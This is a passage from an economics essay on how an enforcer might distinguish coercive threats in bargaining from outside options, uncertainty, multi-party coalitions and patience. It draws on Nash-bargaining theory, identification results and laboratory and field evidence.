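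Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, argues that coercion is objectionable because it creates asymmetries of power, and applies this argument to withholding aid as well as to blackmail. On this view, an enforcer would have some reason to worry about any deal in which one side had far more to lose than the other if talks failed, even if nobody had violated a right or departed from custom.

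### The no-threat benchmark

In their book on strategic bargaining models, Houba and Bolt call the situation in which nobody has any threats available "the natural benchmark" for negotiations with threats. They count any action that negotiators can take outside the negotiating room as a threat, such as a strike or a trade war. The benchmark suits their purpose because the models with threats extend the models without them, so comparing the two isolates the threats' effect. An enforcer who adopted it would record the full effect of those actions, lawful or not, as excess. Those actions could include the second vendor's hot-dog sales at the beach.

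The equilibrium without commitments is more selective. It keeps actions a party would take for its own sake and removes those it would take only to pressure the other side. This resembles Grant Lamond's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, that a coercive threat is distinctively wrong because the threatener proposes to do something "because it is unwelcome to the recipient".

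The enforcer has to work out this equilibrium for the game as it was before anyone made a commitment. Suppose A signs a contract to pay a third party 15 if the talks fail and A does not carry out the sabotage. Sabotage then becomes A's best action if the talks fail, since it costs only 10. An enforcer who took the contract as given would include the sabotage in the reference point.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that a threat-based disagreement point can leave a party worse off than the ordinary equilibrium. In its example, both players get 3 in equilibrium. The second player can threaten an action that would reduce the first player's payoff to −3 and its own to 2. If they bargain from that threat point, they agree on 2.5 for the first player and 4.75 for the second. The first player would get 3 without negotiation and 4 if they bargained from the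 equilibrium.

The same can happen in the sabotage game. If A's sabotage would reduce B's payoff by 100 instead of 40, the split is 90/10, and B gets less than the 20 it would have had from peaceful failure. An enforcer who is sure of that 20 has strong evidence of a threat, because no bargaining weight can explain why B accepted less than it would have had if bargaining had failed peacefully.

Apart from the problem of commitment, Treutlein doubts that threat points are the right disagreement points because it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. Treutlein also notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on the choice of default outcome, and that the equilibrium is not always a good default when there are more than two parties. In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 in equilibrium, but the first two can get 8 each by cooperating,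 which leaves the third with 5. The third player loses 10 although nobody has threatened it, and an enforcer who measured from the equilibrium could mistake this for coercion. For such games, Treutlein suggests using as the default the best a player can get when the others may form any efficient compromise among themselves, however bad for that player, but may not make outright threats.

### Threat-resistant bargaining rules

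Some theorists have tried to change the bargaining rule so that threats do not benefit those who make them. Diffractor (2022) objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other.

Diffractor's first remedy was to make an equilibrium the fallback and divide the gains equally from there. In an equilibrium, each player's fallback is its best response to the other's, so each will still want to carry it out if the talks collapse. But many games have more than one equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first driver swerves in one equilibrium and the second in another, and each driver would propose the one in which the other swerves. A comment on the post points out that nobody sees the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoid, which would be a difficulty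 for any enforcer.

Diffractor then proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For two players who can pay each other, it differs from the coco value only in how it adjusts an equal split for the strength of their positions. The ROSE value uses what each player could claim by choosing its action first and then paying the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for the pair, whereas the coco value uses how far each player can get ahead of the other. A player's claim is the most the pair could earn after that player's action, minus the most the other player could then get by maximizing its own payoff.

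The rule removes the reward for sabotage when it is applied to failed talks in the sabotage game. If A goes first and does no harm, the pair can have 40 and B can secure 20 for itself, so A's claim is 20. If A sabotages, the pair can have −10 and B can secure −20, so A's claim is 10. Sabotage lowers both figures by the 40 that B would lose, so that loss cancels out and A's claim falls by the 10 that A would lose. B's claim is 20 without sabotage and 5 with it. Each side's best claim is therefore 20, so the adjustment is zero and the reference split is 50/50.

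Diffractor proved that the ROSE value stays the same if players gain ways to destroy each other's payoffs without lowering their own. Some conditional threats still work, however. Keeping the value unchanged in this way also requires giving up the coco value's axiom that an additional strategy never leaves a player worse off.

The ROSE value can give strange results as a reference point for ordinary trade. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf and can only throw it away or sell it to one customer, who values it at $3. The Nash solution sets the price at $1.50. The ROSE value sets it at about one cent, because the baker has no better use for the loaf. If the two agree on a price before the baker spends $1 on ingredients, the price rises to only about $1.01. An enforcer who used the ROSE value as the reference would treat almost all of the baker's profit as excess.

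## What does an observed split reveal about the disagreement point?

An enforcer that has settled on a reference disagreement point can run the bargaining model backwards to find out how far the parties' real expectations were from it. Under the Nash solution with money payoffs, rearranging the formula for A's share x of a sum y gives

dA − dB = 2x − y

which is 40 for the 70/30 split. That is one equation with two unknowns, so many disagreement points fit, and measuring the split more precisely does not narrow them down.

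| Disagreement point (A, B) | What could have produced it if the reference point is (0, 0) | What each side gains by agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| (−60, −100) | A threat that would ruin both sides | 130 |
| (−5, −45) | A threat that would cost A a little | 75 |
| (0, −40) | A threat that would cost A nothing | 70 |
| (40, 0) | Something good for A to fall back on, and no threat | 30 |

The disagreement points consistent with a 70–30 split all lie on a line that ends at (70, 30), where neither side would gain anything by agreeing. The deal is the same whether a breakdown would be a disaster, as at (−60, −100), or would harm nobody, as at (40, 0).

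The enforcer can still work out how strong a threat would have had to be. If the reference point is (0, 0) and only a threat by A moved the parties away from it, the threat's net harm must have been 40, twice A's excess. Carrying out a threat rarely benefits the party that made it, so B must have stood to lose at least 40. If B also made a threat, as in the sabotage game, A's must have been even stronger.

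This is enough to rule out some explanations. If A could have inflicted a loss of at most 25 on B, a threat could explain at most 12.5 of A's excess of 20, and something else must account for the rest.

The figure of 40 assumes that both sides were sure A would carry out the threat. *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) models a threat that its holder may or may not carry out, so the disagreement payoffs are averages weighted by the probability that the holder does. On this view, a threat with a net harm of 80 that both sides think A has a 50% chance of carrying out leads to the same 70/30 split as a certain threat with a net harm of 40. The backward calculation therefore recovers only the harm multiplied by the probability.

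### When payoffs do not trade one for one

The calculation is this simple because each unit of money A gives up adds exactly one unit to what B has. Not every bargain allows such one-for-one transfers. When two countries divide up a set of joint projects, for instance, the projects one country wants most may be expensive for the other.

Suppose that, near the agreement, raising A's payoff by one unit costs B s units. At the Nash solution, no small change in the agreement can increase the product of the two gains. Giving A a small extra amount e adds e × (B's gain) to the product and takes away s × e × (A's gain). These two effects must cancel out, so

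B's gain / A's gain = s.

Any disagreement point that keeps this ratio leads to the same agreement. If the frontier of feasible payoffs is smooth, these points form a straight line through the agreement with slope s. When the two sides are splitting money, s is 1 and they gain equally.

If s is 2, the disagreement points (50, 20), (40, 0) and (30, −20) all produce an agreement that pays A 60 and B 40, since B's gain is twice A's in each case. The difference dA − dB is 30, 40 or 50, so the split no longer determines even that difference. An enforcer who knows s can recover the weighted difference 2dA − dB, which is 80 at all three points. One who wrongly assumes that s is 1 will calculate dA − dB as 20, which is wrong for all three. If the frontier has a corner at the agreement, the possible disagreement points fill a wedge instead of a line.

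### Any split fits some disagreement point

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2012), in *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, consider an observer with ideal data, who knows exactly how the shares vary with the sum at stake and with every other observable circumstance. The observer does not know the parties' utilities or their disagreement payoffs. They prove that any rule for dividing the whole sum, however strange, is then consistent with Nash bargaining. The proof is short:

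1. Take any rule that assigns shares to circumstances, and any utility functions for the two parties.
2. Wherever the parties agree, suppose that each one's disagreement payoff equals the utility of the share it actually received.
3. Any other division would give one party less than its disagreement payoff, and that party would refuse. The observed split is the only acceptable one, so it is the Nash solution.
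4. Wherever the parties fail to agree, suppose that their disagreement payoffs are too high for any division to satisfy both.

The result doesn't depend on the second step's assumption that people bargain over deals that bring them nothing, which may seem questionable. Under that assumption, the disagreement point in the 70/30 example is (70, 30), the same as the agreement. The enforcer can instead choose a point further down the line, so that both sides gain substantially from agreeing, and can do the same for every other observed split.

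Since the utility functions in the first step are arbitrary, an enforcer who knew exactly how much each party valued money would be no better off. Replacing the Nash solution with another one wouldn't help either. Chiappori and colleagues point out that their argument works for any theory in which no party accepts less than its disagreement payoff, as almost every bargaining theory requires. An enforcer therefore can't use the splits to check whether it has the right model, because any pattern of splits would fit.

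Applied economists have usually avoided this difficulty by assuming that utility is proportional to money. Chiappori and colleagues object that anyone who tests the Nash solution this way is also testing that assumption, and can always blame a failure on it. They show that the solution becomes testable under certain restrictions on which circumstances can affect which party's payoffs. Even then, infinitely many combinations of utilities and disagreement payoffs fit the same shares, and identifying the right one requires stronger assumptions.

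### Rival theories that fit the same splits

Data that passed such a test would still not show that the parties bargained as Nash described. Under the restrictions that make the Nash solution testable, Chiappori and colleagues find that the utilitarian theory (the parties maximise the sum of their utilities) and the egalitarian theory (they make the smallest gain as large as possible) fit exactly the same sharing rules as the Nash solution, if the observer is free to choose different utilities for each theory. The weighted Nash solution also fits the same rules. An enforcer who suspects that A simply has a larger bargaining weight therefore could not confirm it from such data, because some version with equal weights would fit just as well. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not equivalent to these theories in this sense.

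*On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion from a finite list of deals showing how the parties divided each sum, which is data an enforcer might actually have. Each party's utility function is unknown, except that more money is always better and each extra pound is worth less than the one before. If the disagreement point is the same in every deal and for every party, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian theories all make the same single prediction, which is that when one party gets more in one deal than in another, every other party does too.

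The utilitarian case shows where the prediction comes from. The parties divide the money so that an extra pound is worth the same to each of them, since otherwise moving a pound from one to another would raise total utility. If a larger deal gives one of them more, an extra pound is worth less to that person than before. It must then be worth less to everyone, so everyone has more.

The converse is harder to prove. For any list of deals in which the shares rise together, Chambers and Echenique construct utility functions under which, at every deal, all parties have the same utility and value an extra pound equally. Each deal then maximises the sum of the utilities, their product and the smallest of them. The same utility functions therefore fit all three theories, so the deals can't be used to tell the theories apart.

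Such a list could easily mislead an enforcer into thinking that no threat was made. Suppose A makes the threat behind (−5, −45) in three separate deals, over 100, 120 and 140. The formula gives splits of 70/30, 80/40 and 90/50. Both parties receive more each time, so with some utility functions, Nash bargainers would have reached all three deals from (0, 0) without any threat.

A threat that begins partway through the record is easier to notice. If the parties first divide 100 equally and later divide another 100 into 70 for A and 30 for B, none of the three theories can explain the change with a fixed disagreement point. Either the disagreement point moved or the theories are wrong about these parties. If it moved, the cause could still be a new buyer for A's goods rather than a threat.

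### When the disagreement points are known

The theories make different predictions when the disagreement points vary between deals and the observer knows their values in money. Suppose two parties split 100 equally when the disagreement point is (0, 0) and 70/30 when it is (40, 0). This contradicts the utilitarian theory, under which the disagreement point doesn't affect the split as long as both parties get more than they would without a deal. The Nash and egalitarian theories both predict these splits if utility is proportional to money.

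Chambers and Echenique turn the test for the Nash solution into a system of equations and inequalities. The observer must find utility levels and values for an extra pound such that, within each deal, the value of an extra pound divided by the gain in utility is the same for every party. If no such numbers exist, the parties were not following the Nash solution.

They also show that two deals can be enough to reject a strict version of the egalitarian theory, in which the parties have the same utility function and gain equally. In one deal, the first person goes from a disagreement payoff of 0 to a share of 5, and the second from 7 to 8. In the other, the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 3 to 8. If the gains are equal, going from 0 to 5 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 3 to 8. Going from 0 to 5 includes going from 1 to 2,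 so it must be worth more. Going from 7 to 8 would then have to be worth more than going from 3 to 8, which is impossible because going from 3 to 8 includes going from 7 to 8.

An enforcer looking for hidden threats does not know the disagreement points, and would have little left to infer if it did. These tests would be more useful for choosing a model. The enforcer could run them on deals where it is confident that nobody made a threat, then apply whichever model passes to the suspicious deals. This assumes that people bargain the same way under threat.

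### How strongly people respond in experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the disagreement payoffs and can see how much the split changes with them. The Nash solution with money payoffs predicts that the split moves by half a unit for each unit of change in either side's disagreement payoff. The sum of the sizes of these two responses, the combined effect, should therefore be 1. It is also 1 in a weighted Nash solution, whatever the weights, so the prediction is fairly robust.

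*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) found that people respond to these changes only about half as much as predicted. Subjects knew the sum to be divided and both disagreement payoffs, which varied from 5% to 45% of the sum. In one game, the two bargainers each made a single demand at the same time and got their disagreement payoffs if the demands were incompatible. Their response was about 40% of the predicted size. In the other game, they could exchange proposals freely until a deadline, and the response was about 60% of the predicted size. Experience and moderately higher stakes made little difference. Risk aversion cannot explain such a weak response, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

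An obvious explanation is that people favour an equal split. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, tested this with 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen, who bargained over £10. They earned their disagreement payoffs by encoding strings of letters as numbers, at 15p a string, and some had a much easier version of the task. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5 and would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split.

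The combined effect was weakest, at 0.25, in agreements where the bargainers made single demands and neither had earned more than half the sum. It was 0.68 when such pairs could negotiate freely. When one person had earned more than half, it was 0.72 with single demands and 0.87 with free negotiation. Only the 0.87 was statistically compatible with the predicted value of 1. Bargainers came close to the theory's prediction when they could negotiate freely and an equal split was no longer a sensible compromise.

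Other experiments fall in the same range. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate a response of about three-quarters of the prediction from a 2007 experiment by Fischer and colleagues, and report one of 48% to 88%, depending on the measure, in a 1993 experiment by Kahn and Murnighan. Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, found a stronger response to disagreement payoffs that subjects had earned than to ones assigned at random. A threat is hardly an earned advantage in this sense, but a coercer may still be willing to exploit it.

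None of these bargainers could threaten anyone, but some of those in an experiment by Heinicke and colleagues could. Pairs of people online had a minute to divide 100 tokens, and in some versions one of them held a "nuclear option". If the talks failed, the holder could reduce the other person's payoff to 0 by accepting a payoff of 9, far less than the holder would otherwise have received. A purely selfish holder would never do this, so the option should have had no effect when both bargainers were selfish and knew it of each other. Holders used it in fewer than 3% of all encounters.

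Across all the disagreement points, threat holders who reached an agreement got significantly more than people in the same role without a threat. Threat holders as a whole did not earn significantly more, because some carried out the threat and others pushed through agreements that were worse than no deal. Their targets lost 2.5 tokens on average. The gain in agreed shares was largest when the target had a good disagreement payoff to lose and the holder had a poor one.

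The same experiment weakens the case for treating a deal that is worse than peaceful failure as strong evidence of a threat. When both people had a disagreement payoff of 60, about 24% of pairs without a nuclear option still agreed to divide the 100 tokens, which left at least one person worse off than if they had refused. Such agreements became 24 percentage points more common, on average, when holders could visibly activate the option during the talks, so an enforcer who saw one would still have grounds for suspicion.

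### How a weak response hides a threat

The backward calculation doubles the excess to get the net harm of a threat. This is right only if each unit of net harm moves the split by half a unit. If the response is weaker, the enforcer's estimate is too low, and by a simple proportion:

estimated net harm = combined effect × true net harm.

A threat with a net harm of 40 should turn a 50/50 split into 70/30. If the combined effect is 0.68, the parties settle at about 63.5/36.5, and the enforcer infers a net harm of 27. The table applies Anbarci and Feltovich's four results to this threat and gives the net harm that would actually be needed for a 70/30 split.

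| How the parties bargain | Could one side get more than half by refusing? | Combined effect | Estimate when the true net harm is 40 | Net harm needed for 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single demands | No | 0.25 | 10 | 157 |
| Free negotiation | No | 0.68 | 27 | 59 |
| Single demands | Yes | 0.72 | 29 | 55 |
| Free negotiation | Yes | 0.87 | 35 | 46 |

An enforcer who knew the combined effect could correct the estimate by dividing it by that effect. But the effect depends on how the parties negotiated, which the enforcer may not have seen, and the experimental figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 0.05 to 0.46. The experiments also used small sums and disagreement payoffs that were never negative, so applying their figures to threats of serious loss is a guess.

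The correction would also fail for many individual deals, because the degree of under-response varies between people. Where neither side had earned more than half the sum, 42% of agreements in free negotiation and 54% of those with single demands were exactly equal, even though nearly all of these bargainers had unequal disagreement payoffs. If threats work in the same way, a large share of them would produce no excess, and dividing by 0.68 would leave the estimate at zero.

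Weak responses can also create an excess when nobody made a threat, because the enforcer uses the same formula to calculate the reference split. When Heinicke and colleagues gave one person a disagreement payoff of 30 and the other 60, with no nuclear option, the formula predicted a split of 35/65, but the average agreement was about 40/60. An enforcer would calculate an excess of 5 for the weaker party and infer that it had made a threat with a net harm of 10.

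## Can a good outside option produce the same split as a threat?

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. A could get 70 by dealing with somebody else, and B has no alternative. A 70/30 split would then be unsurprising, but A's commitment to harm B produced the same split in the running example. To tell the two cases apart, an enforcer needs to know how much an outside option should change a deal. Economists have modelled this in two ways.

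The conventional rule, known as split-the-difference, treats the outside option as A's disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, so A gets 65 with an option worth 30 and 85 with one worth 70. The rival rule is the outside option principle, also called deal-me-out, which Muthoo applied to the offers for Aruna's house. Under this rule, an option changes the deal only if its holder would rather leave than accept what they would get without it. An option worth 30 therefore leaves the split at 50/50, while one worth 70 raises A's share only to 70.

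| Value of A's option | A's share under split-the-difference | A's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

### Why a weak option may not matter

The argument for the principle uses the alternating-offers approach of Binmore and colleagues' 1986 paper. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof that such talks have only one outcome if neither side believes threats that the other would not want to carry out. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 and each round of delay makes any deal worth 10% less to both.

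1. Let M be the most that the side making an offer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least.
2. A side that refuses an offer makes the next one. It can then get at most M, which is worth 0.9M now because of the delay, so it will accept anything above 0.9M. The proposer can therefore count on 100 − 0.9M, and m is at least that much.
3. The side that refuses can also count on at least 0.9m, so the proposer can't get more than 100 − 0.9m, and M is at most that much.
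4. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that M − m is at most 0.9 times itself. M and m must therefore be equal, and both are 100/1.9, or about 52.6. The other side gets 47.4.
5. Now let the side that has just refused an offer leave for an option worth 30. It would rather make a counteroffer, which is worth 47.4. The proposer knows this and still offers 47.4.
6. If the option is worth 70, the responder would leave rather than accept 47.4, so the proposer has to offer 70. It need not offer more, because a counteroffer would now be worth only about 66 to the responder.

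The advantage of making the first offer disappears as the rounds get shorter, which leaves 50/50 with the weak option and 70/30 with the strong one.

The result depends on when a party can leave. In the model, a party must hear an offer before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. The survey also describes a version by Avner Shaked, inspired by deals made over the telephone, in which a party can hang up as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That party can then present any offer as final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so more than one split is possible.

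### Leaving, breakdown and deadlock

In the survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail. A party may leave, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may go on forever without agreement. The principle applies only to the first, because only then does a party choose to take an outside option. The payoffs from the other two determine the disagreement point.

Suppose A's 30 is also what A would have if an outside event ended the talks. If the parties settle only because they fear such a breakdown, A's disagreement payoff is 30 and A gets 65. If they settle only because they are impatient, the disagreement point is permanent deadlock, which is worth nothing to either, and A gets 50. If the risk of breakdown per period equals both parties' discount rate, A's disagreement payoff is 15 and A gets 57.5. An enforcer who knew exactly what A's alternative was worth could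 therefore still be unsure of the reference split.

This reasoning also applies to threats. Suppose A threatens to harm B only after walking out, and walking out would leave A with −5. A would rather keep talking, so B can ignore the threat. The threat can move the split to 70/30 only if the harm follows from deadlock or breakdown, or if A is bound to walk out. A strike hurts an employer while the talks continue, so it can affect the wage even if no worker would quit.

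### Experiments on outside options

*Reference points in sequential bargaining*, by Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, followed the set-up of a 1989 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton but used more extreme outside options. The 1989 results had favoured the outside option principle. In this part of the newer study, 136 students in Oslo bargained in pairs over 80 units, which shrank by 10% a round. Each student had an outside option of 20 or 60 and could take it only when responding to an offer, which left the other student with nothing.

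Responders with an option of 20 got 42% to 52% of the sum on average, depending on the proposer's option and on whether the students had earned their options in a task or received them at random. Responders with an option of 60 got 70% to 75%. The theory predicts 75% for them, and about 47% for a responder when both people have the weak option.

These averages fit the principle, but they are weak evidence against split-the-difference. If each person's option is their disagreement payoff, split-the-difference predicts an equal split between two people with 20, and 75% for a responder with 60 against a proposer with 20. Both rules predict that a responder with 20 gets only 25% against a proposer with 60, but these responders got 42% to 52%. A strong option helped people much more when they could take it immediately than when they had to wait for an offer before taking it. An enforcer who saw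 only that one party had a much better alternative would often have predicted a more unequal split than the one that occurred.

Responders also took their outside option in 26% of the pairs with random options and 41% of those with earned ones, although the theory predicts that nobody will. Real alternatives may therefore leave a record of failed talks.

In another part of the experiment, nobody had an outside option of any value, but each person had contributed 20 or 60 units to the sum. Proposers who had earned the right to contribute 60 of the 80 units got about 66% on average, which is close to a 70/30 split, without any threat.

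*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) compares the rules more sharply. It gave 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students, five minutes at a time to divide 150 virtual hens in pairs. They could chat and make offers freely, and each person received a known number of hens if the pair failed to agree. Equal division of the earnings was the most common agreement. On average, though, the agreements were closest to deal-me-out, the most equal division that leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. The Nash solution performed poorly.

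Equal division became rare when it required one person to give up at least 62% of what they would get without a deal. In the other situations the sacrifice was at most 44%, and many people accepted it. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one person would have kept about 80% of the money without a deal. An equal split meant giving up about 40% of that amount, yet a substantial number of pairs chose it. The pairs bargained face to face, which may have made them more generous.

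The participants in Paris and Tokyo had ordinary disagreement payoffs, which should have affected the split whether or not anybody wanted to leave. If people treat these payoffs only as a minimum they must get, many threats should fail too. At the threat point (−5, −45), an equal split still leaves both parties far better off than no deal, so deal-me-out predicts 50/50. Heinicke and colleagues found that people who held a threat got better agreements, which is evidence against concluding that many threats fail.

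### Wages and hospital prices

Wage bargaining offers a test outside the laboratory, because unemployment is most job-seekers' immediate alternative to accepting an offer. Standard models of the labour market treat unemployment as the disagreement point. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, object that once an employer has found a suitable applicant, neither would gain by giving up and searching again, so each can credibly threaten only to delay. In their example, General Motors prepares for talks by building up inventories, and its union by building up strike funds. Neither seriously considers parting for good, so a law that made it costlier to dismiss strikers should not change the wage.

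In Hall and Milgrom's model, unemployment affects the wage mainly because the job might disappear during the talks, which has a probability of about 0.55% a day. The model reproduces the part of the movement in US unemployment that they attribute to productivity, whereas the standard model produces only about a quarter of it. But they chose the 0.55% to achieve this match, so the match doesn't independently confirm the outside option principle.

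Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018) provide more direct evidence in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, using four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. They estimate that wages rose by less than $0.01 for each extra $1 of benefits, and rule out a rise of more than $0.03. Nash bargaining with unemployment as the disagreement point predicts a rise of $0.24 to $0.48. Wages were insensitive to benefits even among workers who had low pay or could expect a long spell without work. The outside option principle would explain this, since few people with a job offer would prefer unemployment, but wages would also be insensitive if employers set them without bargaining. The result is also weak evidence about strong alternatives, such as a rival job offer.

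A health insurer can have a stronger alternative if it leaves some hospitals out of its network, because it can then threaten to replace a hospital in the network with one of them. Ho and Lee (2019), in *Equilibrium Provider Networks*, model this with a rule they call "Nash-in-Nash with Threat of Replacement". The condition in their appendix amounts to the outside option principle. Suppose an insurer and a hospital would together gain 100 from a deal and would normally split it equally. If the insurer could gain 30 by dealing with a replacement, the price doesn't change, because the insurer already gets 50. If it could gain 70, the price falls until the insurer gets 70.

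Using this model and Californian data, Ho and Lee simulate which hospitals insurers would choose to exclude. Insurers obtain substantially lower prices by excluding some hospitals. A ban on exclusion raises hospital prices and premiums, although it may protect patients who live near a hospital that would otherwise be excluded. The simulations assume the principle, so they can't test it, but they suggest what it could cost consumers if an enforcer mistook this kind of bargaining for coercion and stopped it.

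### The power to impose a settlement

Some outside options harm the other side. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, adds one to the alternating-offers model by letting either party try to impose a settlement, for example by going to court or to war. A party that tries this wins everything with some probability and otherwise gets nothing. Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would rather try to impose a settlement than accept what it would get if neither side could. At most one side can be dissatisfied, because the attempt uses up resources on both sides. If neither is dissatisfied, the option to impose a settlement doesn't affect the deal.

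Suppose imposing a settlement would give A an 80% chance of winning all 100 and cost each side 10. A would then expect 70 and B would expect 10. If they would otherwise split the money equally, A is dissatisfied with 50, and B has to offer 70. A's power to impose a settlement works like an outside option, since A would gain by using it and needs no commitment. It also works like a threat, because B would expect 40 less than under an equal split.

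Whether the 70/30 deal is coercive depends on the baseline. An entitlement baseline includes a lawsuit that A would win on a valid claim, so A has no excess in that case. It excludes an invasion, even one that A would win, so the excess there is 20. Using the equilibrium without commitments as the baseline would remove this distinction, because an invasion that A would gain from carrying out would count as part of the legitimate alternative. An enforcer who used that baseline would detect only threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out.

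In Powell's full model, each side's cost of imposing a settlement is known only to that side. The satisfied side makes the offer that is best for it on average, and the other side either accepts or imposes a settlement. Suppose B knows only that A's cost is between 5 and 25, with every value equally likely. Imposing a settlement is then worth between 55 and 75 to A, and B's best offer is 72.5. There is a one-in-eight chance that A refuses and imposes a settlement; otherwise A accepts and gets 72.5. If an enforcer learned that imposing a settlement was worth only 60 to A, it would calculate an excess of 12.5, which would reflect B's uncertainty rather than a further threat.

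### When only one side knows its alternative

Uncertainty about alternatives can have a larger effect. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2024) studies parties who know what every possible deal is worth to both of them, but not the other's disagreement payoff, which is what the other would get without a deal. Both know that some deal would be better for each of them than none. If the parties can trade payoffs at a constant rate, as when dividing money, and every combination of their possible disagreement payoffs could occur, then any arrangement that always leads to an efficient agreement must give each party the same expected payoff however good its alternative is.

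When the two sides' alternatives are unrelated, reporting a better one can't get someone a better deal, because if it did, everyone would report one. Van Damme and Lang prove that this also holds when one side's alternative is a clue to the other's, which is less obvious.

Suppose A's outside option might be worth either 30 or 70. For the parties always to agree, A must expect at least 70 from the deal, because otherwise an A with the better option would leave. Since A's expected payoff can't depend on which option it has, an A whose option is worth only 30 must also expect at least 70. A can therefore get a 70/30 deal because of an option it does not have, without saying anything false about it. An enforcer who checked A's real alternative would find an unexplained excess of 20.

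The parties can avoid this result if they sometimes fail to agree. B might offer 50 and accept that A will leave if A has the better option. So if shares rise with the value of the private alternative across similar deals, some talks should fail or be wasteful. If shares rise this way but the parties always reach efficient deals, the enforcer should look for an explanation that both sides could observe, such as a public offer from another buyer or a threat.

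### More than two parties

With three or more parties, some of them can leave together. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends the Nash solution to this case. It derives a rule from a set of axioms that subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff, as Nash did, but treats what a group could get by leaving only as a constraint. The group's alternative affects the split only if its members would otherwise get too little to stay.

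Suppose three parties divide 120, none of them can get anything alone, and equal division gives them 40 each. If two of them could get 70 together by leaving, the split stays the same, because they already have 80. If they could get 100, the split becomes 50, 50 and 20. The third party loses half its share, although nobody has threatened to harm it. If the pair instead received its 100 first and then split the remaining 20 equally with the third party, the third party would get only 10.

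A party's payoff from leaving may also depend on how the others react. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three identical countries share the benefits of controlling pollution, and each gets about 3.46 from full cooperation. A country that leaves gets 3.50 if the other two keep cooperating, but only 2.67 if they stop. The other two do better by continuing to cooperate, so leaving is attractive and full cooperation fails. To value the option of leaving, an enforcer would have to predict what the remaining countries would do.

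### The size of the enforcer's error

The table shows four mistakes an enforcer could make if the outside option principle is correct and B has no alternative. As before, the enforcer doubles the excess to estimate the net harm of a threat.

| A's position | Actual split (A/B) | The enforcer's mistake | Calculated excess | Estimated net harm | True net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option worth 70, no threat | 70/30 | Ignores the option | 20 for A | 40 | 0 |
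| Option worth 30, no threat | 50/50 | Uses the option as A's disagreement payoff | 15 for B | 30 | 0 |
| Option worth 30, threat | 65/35 | Uses the option as A's disagreement payoff | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Option worth 60, threat | 70/30 | Doubles the excess over 60 | 10 for A | 20 | 40 |

In the first mistake, the enforcer takes an honest party with a strong alternative for a coercer. In the second, it suspects B because A got nothing extra for an option that A would never have used. In the third, A did make a threat, but the enforcer attributes the threat's whole effect to the option. In the fourth, the enforcer miscalculates the net harm. A's threat alone would bring A 70, so the option has no effect on the deal, and the enforcer should calculate the net harm from the 50/50 split that deadlock without a threat would produce.

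The two rules differ most when A's option is worth half the sum, where they predict shares of 75 and 50 for A. Choosing the wrong rule then changes the estimated net harm by 50. With an option worth 30, the predicted shares differ by only 15. An enforcer who doesn't know why the parties were in a hurry to settle can use both rules as bounds. If A has a 70/30 deal and a verified option worth 30, A's share exceeds the predicted share by between 5 and 20, and a threat that explained this excess would need a net harm of between 10 and 40.

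## Can patience, risk aversion or skill produce the same split as a threat?

Suppose A has no outside option, failed talks would leave both sides with nothing, and nobody has made a threat. A can still get 70 out of 100 if A is more patient than B, if B is more afraid of losing the deal, or if A is the better negotiator. An enforcer can verify an outside option by asking the other buyer, but patience, risk aversion and skill are much harder to check.

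### Patience

The alternating-offers model, from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), allows one side to mind waiting more than the other. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by δA for A and by δB for B, where both are between 0 and 1. Let x be A's share when A makes the offer, and y be A's share when B does.

1. B offers A exactly what waiting for the next round is worth to A, so y = δA × x.
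2. A leaves B exactly what waiting is worth to B, so 100 − x = δB × (100 − y).
3. Solving these two equations gives x = 100 × (1 − δB) / (1 − δA × δB).

Now let the offers alternate quickly. Let rA and rB be the discount rates, the rates per year at which delayed money loses value for each side. If a round lasts a small fraction t of a year, 1 − δB is about rB × t, and 1 − δA × δB is about (rA + rB) × t. The t cancels, and A's share of the sum becomes

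rB / (rA + rB).

If A's rate is 3% and B's is 7%, they settle at 70/30. A large company and a small supplier could borrow at these rates. Under an equal split of 100, a year's delay would cost A 1.5 and B 3.5, so A can hold out longer. At 70/30, it would cost each of them 2.1. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so 0.3% and 0.7% lead to the same deal.

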